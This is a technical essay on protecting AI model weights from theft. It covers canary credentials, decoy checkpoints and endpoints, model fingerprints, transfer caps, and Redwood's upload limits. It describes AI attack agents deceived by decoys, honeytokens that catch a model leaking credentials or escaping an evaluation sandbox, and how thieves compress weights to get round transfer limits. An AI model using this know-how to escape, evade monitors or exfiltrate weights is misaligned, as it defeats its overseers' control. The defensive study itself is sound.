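In August and September 2026, a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr ran a small group of honeypots on the public internet with a colleague, Glenn Thorpe. The honeypots offered visitors configuration files containing canary AWS keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that an automated thief took 52 or 53 of them in six days (it gives both totals).

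On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys. Ten seconds later, it tried 19 times to run Amazon's cheapest text model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one key and tried the same thing ten seconds later. AWS refused all 20 requests. hrbrmstr gives timings only for these two runs, so the ten-second delay may not hold for the other stolen keys.

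The thief also searched for the settings files of AI coding tools and for OpenAI and Anthropic credentials. This looks like the first step in LLMjacking, since a thief can use a cheap request to check that a key works before selling it. The canary also exposed a theft involving the Brussels machine, which did not appear in the honeypots' own logs.

These thefts show that canaries quickly catch someone who tests every key without inspecting it. They show little about a spy inside an AI company's network, who has more reason to be careful. If a real key had been in the same file, a thief this fast could have been using it for half an hour before a slow canary service sent its alert. A company should therefore record which real credentials are stored near each canary, so that it can revoke them as soon as the canary goes off.

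### Other kinds of honeytoken

| Kind | What sets off the alert | What the alert shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | A request signed with the key | The file it came from, the thief's network address and the attempted command | Thieves may recognise it; no alert until someone uses it |
| Unique hostname | A program looking up the name | The file that contained the name | Scanners and indexing programs look up names too |
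| Database row | A query that returns the row, or use of an address or password in it | The account that ran the query, or the table that leaked | Backups and bulk reports read every row |
| Document | Opening the document, which then contacts a hidden link | The network address and program of the reader | No alert if the reader is offline or the software removes the link |
| Cluster credential | An attempt to log in to the cluster's control server | The machine or container it came from | An intruder who already has a working login may ignore it |
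| Entry in an AI agent's tool configuration | A program connecting to the decoy tool | The tool it chose and what it asked for | The company's own agent may connect |

Unique hostnames work well as canaries in a cluster that blocks most outside connections, because many such networks still allow DNS lookups. To trigger an alert, the intruder's software only has to read a configuration file and look up the hostname in it.

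Decoy documents are useful against people who steal know-how, but the hidden link is easily lost. Ding copied text from Google's documents and pasted it into notes, which would have left any such link behind. Raz and colleagues suggest hiding an identifier in the text itself, using invisible characters or unusual wording. An AI service could then check for the identifier when someone uploads the text for analysis. In laboratory tests that combined both methods, the identifier survived changes designed to remove it 97% of the time. The check would work only if the AI service agreed to run it, and a thief could avoid it by using a model on a private machine.

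The newest kind is planted in AI agents' settings files, which list the tools an agent can use. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes adding a false entry named "vault" that leads to a decoy server. The server offers invented tools for reading company secrets and querying a production database. It sends one alert when a visitor reads the list of tools and another when the visitor tries to use one. The second alert includes the visitor's request, such as the name of the secret or the database query, so the security team can see what the intruder is looking for.

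### Where to plant them

Honeytokens work best in places where an intruder is likely to look but honest staff are not. In a training cluster, the obvious places are the machines where engineers start jobs, the containers (isolated packages) that programs run in, and the store of secrets those programs use. A storage key whose name suggests access to old checkpoints is attractive bait. It should not be in any list of credentials that the training software tries automatically, or the software could set it off after an ordinary failed login.

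Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, recommends putting a unique canary in every container and another on every cloud machine, where only the machine's administrator account can read it. An alert from the container's canary means the intruder has broken into one program, while an alert from the administrator's canary means the intruder probably controls the whole machine. Cox co-founded Tracebit, which sells software for distributing canaries on this scale, but the reasoning is sound whichever supplier is used. A large cluster would need thousands of canaries, too many to create, register and replace by hand.

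A *build pipeline* is the set of programs that assembles and tests software whenever an engineer changes the code. It is risky because it has access to passwords and runs outside code, which may be malicious, as in the PyTorch case. tl;dr sec describes a free Tracebit tool that puts fresh canary AWS keys and remote-login keys on the build machine at the start of each run, so an alert identifies the project, job and exact code version. Tracebit checked the tool against an attack on several software projects, including LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, and found that the canaries would have raised alerts.

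In an *evaluation sandbox*, an isolated system for testing models, the intruder could be the model itself. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the program that runs an agent's tools holds the real credentials, while the text the model reads contains only honeytokens. The agent can still do its work, and a honeytoken in its output means it is leaking what it takes to be a real credential. To detect escapes, Cox suggests giving each agent a unique credential for a decoy software registry outside the sandbox, so that a login with it shows which agent got out.

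Canary alerts are harder to interpret in tests of hacking ability, because the model is supposed to look for credentials and try them. Test designers have to put the canaries outside the assigned task and make the boundary clear, or an alert may only show that the model followed its instructions.

Administrators who install honeytokens know where they are, so one who decides to steal the weights can avoid them. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the register of honeytokens with a small team that has no access to the weights, and by letting that team add some that the cluster's administrators don't know about. Even then, a researcher who is allowed to read a checkpoint can copy it with a normal login without triggering a honeytoken.

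### The chance of catching an intruder

Suppose an intruder finds n credentials, of which k are decoys, and tries m of them at random. The chance of using at least one decoy is

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible choices that contain no decoys.

If 10 of a company's 100 credentials are decoys, an intruder who tries one credential has a 10% chance of using a decoy. The chance rises to about 67% with 10 tries and about 95% with 25. If the company adds 10 more decoys to the same 90 real credentials, an intruder who tries 10 has about an 88% chance of using a decoy.

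If the intruder recognises and avoids 5 of the original 10 decoys, the other 5 remain among 95 credentials, and the chance of using at least one decoy in 10 tries falls from 67% to about 43%. A few convincing decoys can therefore be more useful than many obvious ones.

Real intruders don't choose credentials at random. The thief in hrbrmstr's honeypots apparently tested keys in bulk, which makes detection almost certain. A patient spy may look for the one credential that opens the checkpoint store and use nothing else, in which case decoys elsewhere won't detect the spy. An intruder who takes over a program that already has permission to read the weights doesn't need to find a credential at all. Canary credentials can't detect this, so the company still needs the access records described earlier.

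The formula also leaves out what happens after the alert. If the security team misses one alert in five, the 67% becomes 54%. Even a company with good tools can miss an alert. During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's security system did not mark its alert as critical or call the staff on duty, according to the company's account, quoted by Cox. A canary can also stop working unnoticed, for example if someone deletes its AWS user or its alerts go to a former employee. The simplest check is to trigger each canary periodically and see whether the right person gets a call.

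### Experiments with human attackers

The largest controlled experiment is the Tularosa Study, in which professional *red teamers*, people companies hire to attack their systems, spent a day attacking a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of them. Every participant faced 50 real machines, and about half also faced 50 decoys, which responded to scans like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers also told some participants in each half that the network might contain deception, which gave four groups.

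Participants with no decoys and no warning reported an average of 8.4 successful break-ins, compared with 2.3 for those with decoys but no warning and 1.9 for those with decoys and a warning. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Every participant who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting that they had broken into a real machine.

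That last result is weaker than it sounds, because half of the machines were decoys and a single packet sent to any of them triggered an alert, so anyone who scanned the network would have been detected. A canary credential is much harder to touch by accident. The experiment is therefore better evidence that decoys slow people down than that a few hidden credentials would catch them.

The effect of the warning is more relevant to credentials. Participants warned about possible deception set off their first alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for those without a warning, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned group made less progress overall. It could also mean that warned participants became more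 careful about logging in, which would make canary credentials less effective against intruders who suspect deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested a different kind of deception on 59 computer specialists, most of whom had no experience of attacking networks. For 29 of them, software secretly interfered with certain commands, for example by reporting a successful connection that had failed or by damaging a copied file. Significantly fewer of these participants stole the target file than in the control group. Those who did took 106 minutes on average, compared with 76 in that group, and only 41% of the deceived participants suspected deception. The researchers barred participants from using several tools that would have avoided the tricks,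 so the effect would probably be smaller in practice.

Simpler studies support the same conclusion. In *Honeyquest* (2024), 47 people answered questions about files and network data that sometimes contained traps. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that the traps reduced their chance of finding a real weakness by about 22% on average. A small experiment described in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) suggests that people can spot honeypots left on their default settings. None of these studies measured how often a canary key catches a skilled intruder who is trying to steal one particular file.

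### Experiments with AI agents

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) comes closest to testing this with AI agents. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, built a mock database service with a deliberate flaw, a debugging page that revealed the real key. In the first trial, the decoys, including a fake backup file containing a canary key, were elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, a small AI model went straight to the debugging page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without visiting any decoy.

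Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 under each of three conditions. With the flaw in place, the model stole the records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the page, the model never stole them. It also never stole them when the page gave out a canary key instead of the real one. In 19 of those 20 sessions, the model used the canary key, and the system detected the model and cut it off.

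All of the prevention came from removing the flaw, and the canary added detection. The bait's position also mattered a great deal, since the agent ignored canaries beside its route but nearly always used one on it. The result is limited because Ghifiardi told the model where to find the page in the 60 sessions, and both models were much weaker than the leading ones.

Tests with stronger models come mostly from Tracebit, which has an interest in the outcome. In its first test, ten leading models made 951 attack runs against a real AWS account set up for the purpose, and took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator control. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that canaries gave a warning before the first critical action in 95.9% of the successful runs, with a median lead of 8 minutes. That is enough time for an automatic response, but perhaps not for an analyst who is asleep when the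 alert arrives.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) covers 152 runs with five models. The decoy was a stored secret containing text Tracebit wrote to trigger the models' safety refusals. The share of runs in which a model completed at least one of ten possible attacks fell from 91% to 15%, and every successful attack in an account with the decoy also set off an alert. But Tracebit had told the models to explore the whole account and cause as much impact as possible, which made them likely to open a decoy. A thief who wanted only a checkpoint would have less reason to explore the account.

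Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports the largest effects, from 773 runs across seven models. The company added nine tricks to ordinary canaries, including a recovery service that wasted the agent's time and a false security report that described real targets as canaries. With all nine in place, agents reached at least one goal in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 with ordinary canaries alone. This also shows that canaries alone stop almost nothing when nobody responds to the alerts. More capable models were harder to deceive, and OpenAI's Astra reached a goal in 8 of 10 runs despite the tricks.

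An attacker can also tell an AI agent how to recognise traps. In tests by Cordeiro and colleagues, agents identified 19% of honeypots when they had to interpret the evidence themselves, but 97% when their instructions explained the known signs. These were widely used honeypots with published flaws, so a canary key that a company creates in its own account should be harder to recognise. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that some attack agents can skip machines they suspect of being honeypots, but *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised.

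Deception may be useful even against an agent that avoids every decoy, because checking each credential takes time. OpenAI made this argument in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, as Cox reports. Wariness of decoys could also lead an agent to avoid real credentials, as the false security report did in Tracebit's test. With that report alone, four of the models reached a goal in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40.

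### How rare false alarms are

A well-hidden cloud key generally causes few false alarms, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. Sellers and users of canaries usually say the same of canaries in general, but it is less true of other kinds. Zeltser considers planted web links the most prone to false alarms, since people click on them and indexing programs open every link they find. Many companies also run scanners that search code for forgotten keys and test whether each one still works. These scanners will set off a canary key unless the security team excludes it.

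Staff cause some alerts too. *Honeypots for AI Agents* warns that a developer on a shared machine may come across a planted credential and use it for a real task. An engineer trying to fix an urgent problem might do the same with a key labelled "backup".

AI agents are likely to make false alarms more common. Zeltser's decoy tool would raise an alert in every session if the company's own agent connected to all the tools on its list, so the owner has to disable the decoy's entry for that agent. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a canary it found instead, and lost its access. In another trial, the legitimate agent saw the canary and left it alone. Two trials with small models can't establish a rate, but they show that an AI agent may use a canary without hostile intent.

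Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's canaries go off by accident once a month, while an actual intruder sets one off every three years. Only one alert in 37 is then real. This is still far better than the earlier detector's rate of about one in a thousand, and a team can easily investigate one alert a month. If excluding the company's own scanners and agents reduces accidents to one a year, one alert in four is real.

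With odds like these, a company can safely automate the first response to an alert, as long as that response is small and easy to reverse. When a client used the canary, Ghifiardi's system blocked that client for 15 minutes and left the others alone. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker who tried to log in to a decoy server lost access to the real service within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. On a training cluster, the automated response might cut the outside connections of the machine where the canary was planted but let its job continue while an analyst finds out who used the key.

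## Canaries in model files, decoy models and fingerprints

Canary credentials don't catch every thief, so a company can also plant a decoy model for intruders to find, or mark the real model so that the company can recognise a stolen copy later.

### Files that raise an alert when loaded

Most formats for saving a model hold only numbers and a description of how they fit together. The security company 8kSec explains that Pickle, a format built into the Python programming language, also stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these run when someone loads the file. Criminals exploit this, and Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files on platforms such as Hugging Face that download remote-control software when a victim loads them.

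NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* uses the same feature for defense. James Ruiz, a cadet at the US Military Academy, built the prototype with NVIDIA's AI red team. A script first requests a unique hostname from Thinkst's canary service and records where the file will be stored. It then inserts a little code into an ordinary pickle model, leaving the model working normally, and uploads the modified file to a storage folder that staff have no reason to open.

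The inserted code runs when an intruder loads the file, not when they download it. It looks up the hostname, and Thinkst then sends the security team an alert that identifies the folder. The alert usually gives the address of the name server that passed on the lookup, not that of the intruder's computer.

By then the intruder may have copied the real checkpoints too. And a careful thief would load the file on a machine with no internet connection, so the company would never find out.

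Another problem is that pickle is going out of use for model weights. NVIDIA itself prefers *safetensors*, a format that consists of a short header and raw numbers, with no instructions to run. Since early 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has also refused by default to run arbitrary code from pickle files. Tools built to catch malicious pickle files could also find or remove canaries. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a scanner that looks for suspicious code without loading the file. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) describes a tool that strips the code out, with a reported success rate of 100%.

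The prototype seems to have had few direct successors. Most later work has been on decoy servers and on marks in the weights or the model's answers. A company that uses safetensors could still plant a pickle canary disguised as an old checkpoint, or put a canary hostname in the settings file beside a safetensors decoy. It shouldn't keep its real models in pickle just to use the canary, because anyone with write access could then hide malicious code in them.

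### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy checkpoint needs no embedded code if the storage system raises the alert. The security team saves a false checkpoint, turns on read logging for its folder and writes a rule that flags any read. The alert doesn't depend on the file format or on where the thief later loads the file. It can arrive within minutes, before most of the file has been copied.

To be believable, the decoy needs a name that fits the company's own scheme, the usual number and size of pieces, and dates that match a plausible training run. A decoy filled with random numbers would still trigger the alert, but a thief who tested the file would soon notice. A renamed open-weight model of the right size would fool the thief for longer. Storing two terabytes costs roughly $50 a month at typical cloud prices. Most of the cost is staff time, because someone has to exclude backup programs from the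 alert rule and keep the decoy looking current.

None of the experiments in the previous section used a decoy checkpoint, so nobody knows how often an intruder would choose a decoy over the real checkpoint. Decoys in general can waste an AI intruder's time. Tracebit found that, with all of its deceptions in place, OpenAI's Astra spent 81 minutes on a run instead of 9 and completed an average of 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4.

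### Decoy model names and endpoints

People who want to use a model without permission often begin by asking a server which models it has. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports about 31,000 reads of the model lists on its decoy servers between February and June 2026. One visitor sent "Hi" to each of eight listed models 2,619 times, and another tried 31 model names with 40 different keys. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports that visitors from two IP addresses tested more than 73 model *endpoints* (addresses where programs can call a model or request a list of models) over eleven days. Visitors like these would query a false model name along with the real ones.

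A decoy endpoint can work without a model. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitates 14 kinds of AI service on one ordinary server. It answers from pools of prepared replies, with 40 to 60 for each text-generation endpoint, and changes details such as token counts so that repeated replies differ. This costs little and gives attackers no model to misuse. But a visitor can expose the decoy by asking a question that requires reasoning, or by sending enough requests to see replies repeat.

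Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built decoys that imitate Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. They timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays, including the 52 to 54 seconds it takes to switch to a model that is not in memory. The more elaborate decoy can also do simple sums and repeat a word on request, which is useful because about 60% of the prompts sent to the main text endpoint were arithmetic. The simpler decoy gives fixed answers and attracted almost as many addresses (1,799, compared with 1,859 for the elaborate one), so a simple decoy may be enough if the aim is only to detect visitors.

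Public decoys receive too many requests for each one to count as a sign of theft. Elzer and colleagues recorded 290,887 interactions with four decoys in 84 days, and 79% of these were only requests for information about the models or the service. The InferD server received about 430 requests a day. Public decoys are more useful for learning what attackers do. For example, attackers at three addresses sent InferD a program that searches a server for credentials and returns them inside an ordinary-looking reply. A monitor that looks only for new outgoing connections would miss that theft.

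Inside a company's network, a decoy endpoint should receive almost no traffic. It can require a login, so that the alert includes an account name, and then refuse access, as a restricted model would. False alarms are most likely to come from curious staff, since many researchers would try a new model name if they saw it on a list. To reduce these, the company could put the name in an old settings file rather than on a list, or set up decoys at addresses that an outsider might guess, as the address of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos was guessed in April 2026.

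An endpoint can also serve other traps. *Burn After Writing* describes a decoy AI assistant whose answers contained honeytokens and links to further decoys. However, the canary keys in InferD produced no alerts in eight weeks.

### Recognising a stolen model

If a thief takes the real weights unnoticed, the owner may later find a suspicious model and want to know whether it is a copy. A *fingerprint* is a pattern the model already has, and a *watermark* is one the owner adds, although researchers often call both fingerprints. Comparing the files number by number is unreliable because a thief can train the model further (*fine-tuning*), store its weights less precisely (*quantisation*), combine them with another model's (*merging*) or reorder them without changing the model's answers.

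Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, avoid this by measuring how the model processes text. The owner chooses 200 test passages and keeps them secret. For each passage, their method, TrFP, records the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, at the last token. If layer l receives the state hₗ and produces hₗ₊₁, and ‖x‖ means the length of x, the method computes three quantities:

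ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

δₗ = ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁

eₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

The first quantity is how much the layer changes the state, relative to the state's size. The second is how that relative change differs from the previous layer's (set to zero for the first layer), and the third is how far the state has moved since the start. Reordering the numbers in a hidden state doesn't change its length, so it doesn't change these quantities.

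TrFP then subtracts each quantity's average over the 200 passages at that layer and divides by its typical spread. The result records how the model's processing varies from passage to passage. TrFP compares the two models' records layer by layer, matching layers by relative depth if the models have different numbers of layers. The score is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, and two models count as related if they score at least 0.5.

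Tang and colleagues tested this on 56 models from seven families. TrFP correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones, with average scores of 0.887 and 0.248. REEF, an earlier method that compares hidden states directly, wrongly called every unrelated pair related at the same threshold. Further tests measured what happens after common changes:

| Change | Comparisons | Average score | Lowest score |
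|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million to 700 billion tokens | 6 | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |
| Pruning (removing parts of the model) | 6 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Quantisation | 3 | 0.880 | 0.829 |
| Merging (one merged model against its three parents) | 3 | 0.806 | 0.800 |

The researchers also trained two models to escape detection. Their scores fell almost to −1 on the attacker's test passages but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret ones.

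The results are strong, but the samples are small. With no errors in 672 unrelated pairs, the actual false positive rate could still be about 0.45%, even if the pairs were independent. At that rate, a search of 100,000 public models could produce about 450 false matches, so a high score justifies investigation but doesn't prove theft. TrFP also needs the suspect model's hidden states, which an owner usually can't get unless the thief publishes the weights or investigators seize them.

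Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, developed a method called PROSE that needs only the suspect model's answers. Before release, the owner fine-tunes the model so that its conclusions on one subject, such as mathematics, tend to follow secret patterns of meaning. A pattern might be a particular way of relating a calculation to its result, which can survive a change of wording. To check a suspect, the owner asks M new questions and counts the conclusions that match. The threshold is

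τ = Mp + √((M/2) × ln(1/α))

where p is an upper estimate of how often an unmarked model matches by chance, and α is the acceptable risk of a false accusation. With 100 questions, p = 0.0295 and α = 0.001, the threshold rounds up to 22, and the owner claims the model only if more answers than that match. PROSE succeeded in all 57 combinations of marked model and test condition, including fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, with no false accusations. The models were small, with 3 to 7 billion weights.

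Other planted fingerprints have been less robust to some changes to the model. Those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived quantisation and, in most models, fine-tuning. The fingerprint in *CTCC* (2025) weakened as the fingerprinted model's share of a merged model fell. *iSeal* (2025) protects its fingerprint with a secret key, so that a thief can't easily find and remove it and a stranger can't falsely claim to own the model.

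All of these require the owner to act before the theft. If the company adds a mark only before release, a checkpoint stolen during training would not carry it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark quick enough to add to every copy, taking 0.1 seconds to compute on one chip. It hides a 128-bit label in one layer, giving the time and the server the copy came from. A recovered copy could therefore show the owner where and roughly when the theft happened.

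The label is faint because the method spreads it over many weights. If R weights carry one bit, each shifts up or down by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. With 10,000 weights, each shift is only 6% of σ. An owner who knows the secret pattern of ups and downs can add the shifts together. They total 6σ√R, while the random variation in the sum is only about σ√R, so the signal is six times as large as the noise.

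Brown and colleagues recovered the whole label after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the 700 billion in Tang's tests. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the label. Reordering the weights would scramble it, but the owner could probably undo this by matching the weights to the original.

### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights, so the owner can't detect it with a label hidden in the weights and has to put the mark in the model's answers instead. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

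The owner replaces the classifier's last layer with a "honeypot" layer and trains it over 30 rounds. In each round, a small stand-in model learns from the classifier's answers, as a thief's would. The training program then searches for a small patch of pixels that makes the stand-in put any picture in one chosen category, and adjusts the honeypot layer so that its answers remain accurate but pass on this weakness to any model trained on them. After the last round, the owner puts the classifier into service.

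To test a suspect model, the owner shows it pictures with the patch and checks whether the share that lands in the chosen category exceeds a threshold such as 10%. The share was 52% to 93% for copies of protected classifiers, each made with 30,000 queries, and at most 2% for copies of unprotected ones. The owner can also use the patch to sabotage the copy, which worked on 57% to 92% of pictures. But a model that a customer trained on the answers with permission would have the same hidden weakness, and anyone who discovered the patch could exploit it. *Neural Honeytrace* describes a later watermark for copied models, which the owner can add without retraining.

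HoneypotNet doesn't apply to language models, but PROSE can have a similar effect. A model trained on a marked model's answers exceeded the threshold when only 5% of its training data came from the marked subject. This helps an owner detect distillation, but it also means a PROSE match alone can't show whether someone stole the weights or only collected answers. The owner would need the suspect's weights to tell which happened.

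### When each method gives its signal

| Stage | Method | What produces the signal | How a thief could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Decoy name or endpoint | A request to the decoy | Go straight to a known model |
| Copying | Decoy checkpoint | The first read of the file | Know which checkpoint is real |
| Loading | Code in a pickle file | Loading it on a connected machine | Work offline or strip out the code |
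| Later use | TrFP or a label in the weights | The owner's test of the suspect's weights | Keep the weights private |
| Later use | PROSE | The suspect's answers to the owner's questions | Use the model privately, or steal it before the owner marks it |
| Use of a distilled copy | HoneypotNet | The copy's response to patched pictures | Use the copy privately |

Only the decoys at the search and copying stages are likely to give a company time to protect the real weights. A state that runs a stolen model on its own closed network might never produce any of the later signals. A company should start with decoy checkpoints, then label each real copy when creating it, because it can't label a stolen copy afterward. It can leave TrFP until later because it can compute the fingerprint at any time from its own copy of the model.

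## Limiting and detecting bulk transfers of weights

A thief who avoids the decoys and copies a real checkpoint still has to get it out of the company's network, and frontier weights are far larger than most secrets. A reader commenting on the blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that the largest models take up 1 to 10 terabytes, and quotes the phrase "multi-terabyte model weights" from a February 2026 Anthropic report.

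### The timing condition

Detection protects the weights only if the company can notice the transfer and stop it before it finishes:

t(detect) + t(respond) < t(transfer) = 8S / r

Here S is the file size in bytes, r is the transfer rate in bits per second, and timing starts when the first byte leaves.

At 10 gigabits a second, transferring a two-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes. A canary alert that takes half an hour to arrive would come too late, and even a prompt alert leaves an analyst little time, so the first response has to be automatic. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer takes about 18.5 days, which is long enough for people to investigate. But if the thief first compresses the weights fourfold, the transfer takes only 4.6 days. A company that takes 14 days to find an intruder, the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, might interrupt the full-size transfer but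 would probably be too late to stop the compressed one.

Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so stopping a transfer is worthwhile even near the end. But the company also has to remove the intruder. If it only closes one connection, the intruder can send the remaining pieces from another machine.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must still answer quickly and well, which limits how small they can make it. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues tested this by replacing small groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list of typical groups, so the stolen file would need to hold only the list and each match's position in it. They then rebuilt the model and trained it further to recover its abilities.

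They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its size (the paper rounds this to a sixteenth). Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original model. A model compressed to the same size by a leading conventional method scored 23.5%, no better than guessing.

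A model with 7 billion weights lost more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, so a thief with a larger budget might do better. They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked. A company should plan for at least fourteenfold compression, because a thief who wants a frontier model can probably pay for a lot of repair.

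| Size of the file | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| Compressed fourfold | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| Compressed fourteenfold | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 1.3 days |

Compression also makes a very slow theft more likely to succeed. If a company has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, a transfer lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues apply this to weights hidden in a model's ordinary responses. Under their assumptions for a text-only service, transferring a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take 6,000 days at full size and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If p is 0.1%, compression raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. However, the value of p is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If p is 1%,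 the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time.

The defender can do little to prevent compression. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less compressible weights, but this made them only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The defender could also keep transforming the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for one layer with little computation, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder. An attacker who compresses the weights on the company's own machines uses computing power, which host sensors might detect.

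### Alerts, running totals and caps

The simplest check is a volume alert, which fires when a machine sends more than a set amount of data in a set time. Suppose a checkpoint server's threshold is 100 gigabytes an hour. A thief sending 10 gigabits a second would cross it after 80 seconds, with 25 minutes of the transfer left, but one sending 10 megabits a second would move only 4.5 gigabytes an hour and never trigger the alert.

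Running totals for each destination can reveal the slower transfer. It adds up to 108 gigabytes a day, which is conspicuous if the receiving address is new. The thief could split the data among many addresses, so the company also needs a total for each sending machine. It should count separate accounts at the same cloud provider as separate destinations, or uploads to a thief's account could go unnoticed among the company's own.

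Servers that answer customers' requests are easier to check than office computers because they do only one job. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message leave such a server only if it matches an incoming request. The company can also compare the number of bytes sent with the length of the model's answers. But Brown and colleagues warn that the load on these servers varies widely, which could hide a theft.

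A cap on transfer speed slows a transfer, whereas alerts and totals only report it. *SNAS* (2026) describes a software cap for isolated programs on the data platform Snowflake. For each outgoing packet, a small program in the operating system's kernel looks up the permitted rate and calculates the earliest time the packet may leave. If the cap is 10 megabits a second, the system waits 1.2 milliseconds after a 1,500-byte packet before sending the next one.

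A software cap is inexpensive and easy to adjust, but an intruder who controls the operating system can raise it. Capping each machine separately isn't enough, because a thousand machines limited to 10 megabits a second can together send 10 gigabits a second, which brings the transfer time back down to 27 minutes. The company therefore needs to cap the total, at a point that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. The most robust cap is a cable or simple device that physically can't carry data faster than the limit.

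Since legitimate traffic comes in bursts, a company may prefer a *token bucket*, a limiter that lets a sender save up unused allowance. (These tokens are permissions to send data, not pieces of text.) The allowance grows at a steady rate r up to a maximum B, so the most that can leave in time t is

B + r × t

With r at 100 gigabytes a day and B at 20 gigabytes, at most 120 gigabytes can leave on the first day. B has to be much smaller than the compressed weights, or the whole model could leave in one burst.

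### Redwood Research's argument for upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt argued for a cap on outgoing data in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In the most ambitious version of the plan, the cap is so low that the company's servers could not send out all of a model's weights during its whole working life, even if an intruder controlled every server.

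This depends on how much text a model generates compared with its size. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of training text per weight. Greenblatt reasoned that a company expecting to run a model on vastly more text than it trained on would do better to spend more on training. The total text the model processes in use should therefore be at most about a hundred times its training text, and perhaps much less. Most of that is text the model reads, which never has to leave the data centre. The company can also keep rejected drafts and most of the model's reasoning inside.

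Compression shrinks the remaining output. The company puts copies of a weaker model, whose loss it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. When the strong model inside writes an answer, the weak model estimates the probability p of each token, and a method called *arithmetic coding* represents the token with about −log₂ p bits. A token to which the weak model gave a 90% chance takes 0.15 bits, while one with a 0.1% chance takes 10. The copy outside makes the same estimates, so a program there can turn the bits back into the answer.

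Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writing a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. But in Redwood's own small experiment, compression got below 1 bit per token and seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

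To enforce the limit, Redwood proposes splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cable among several independent counters, some built from unusual hardware so that one hidden flaw can't disable them all. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being useful even without that guarantee.

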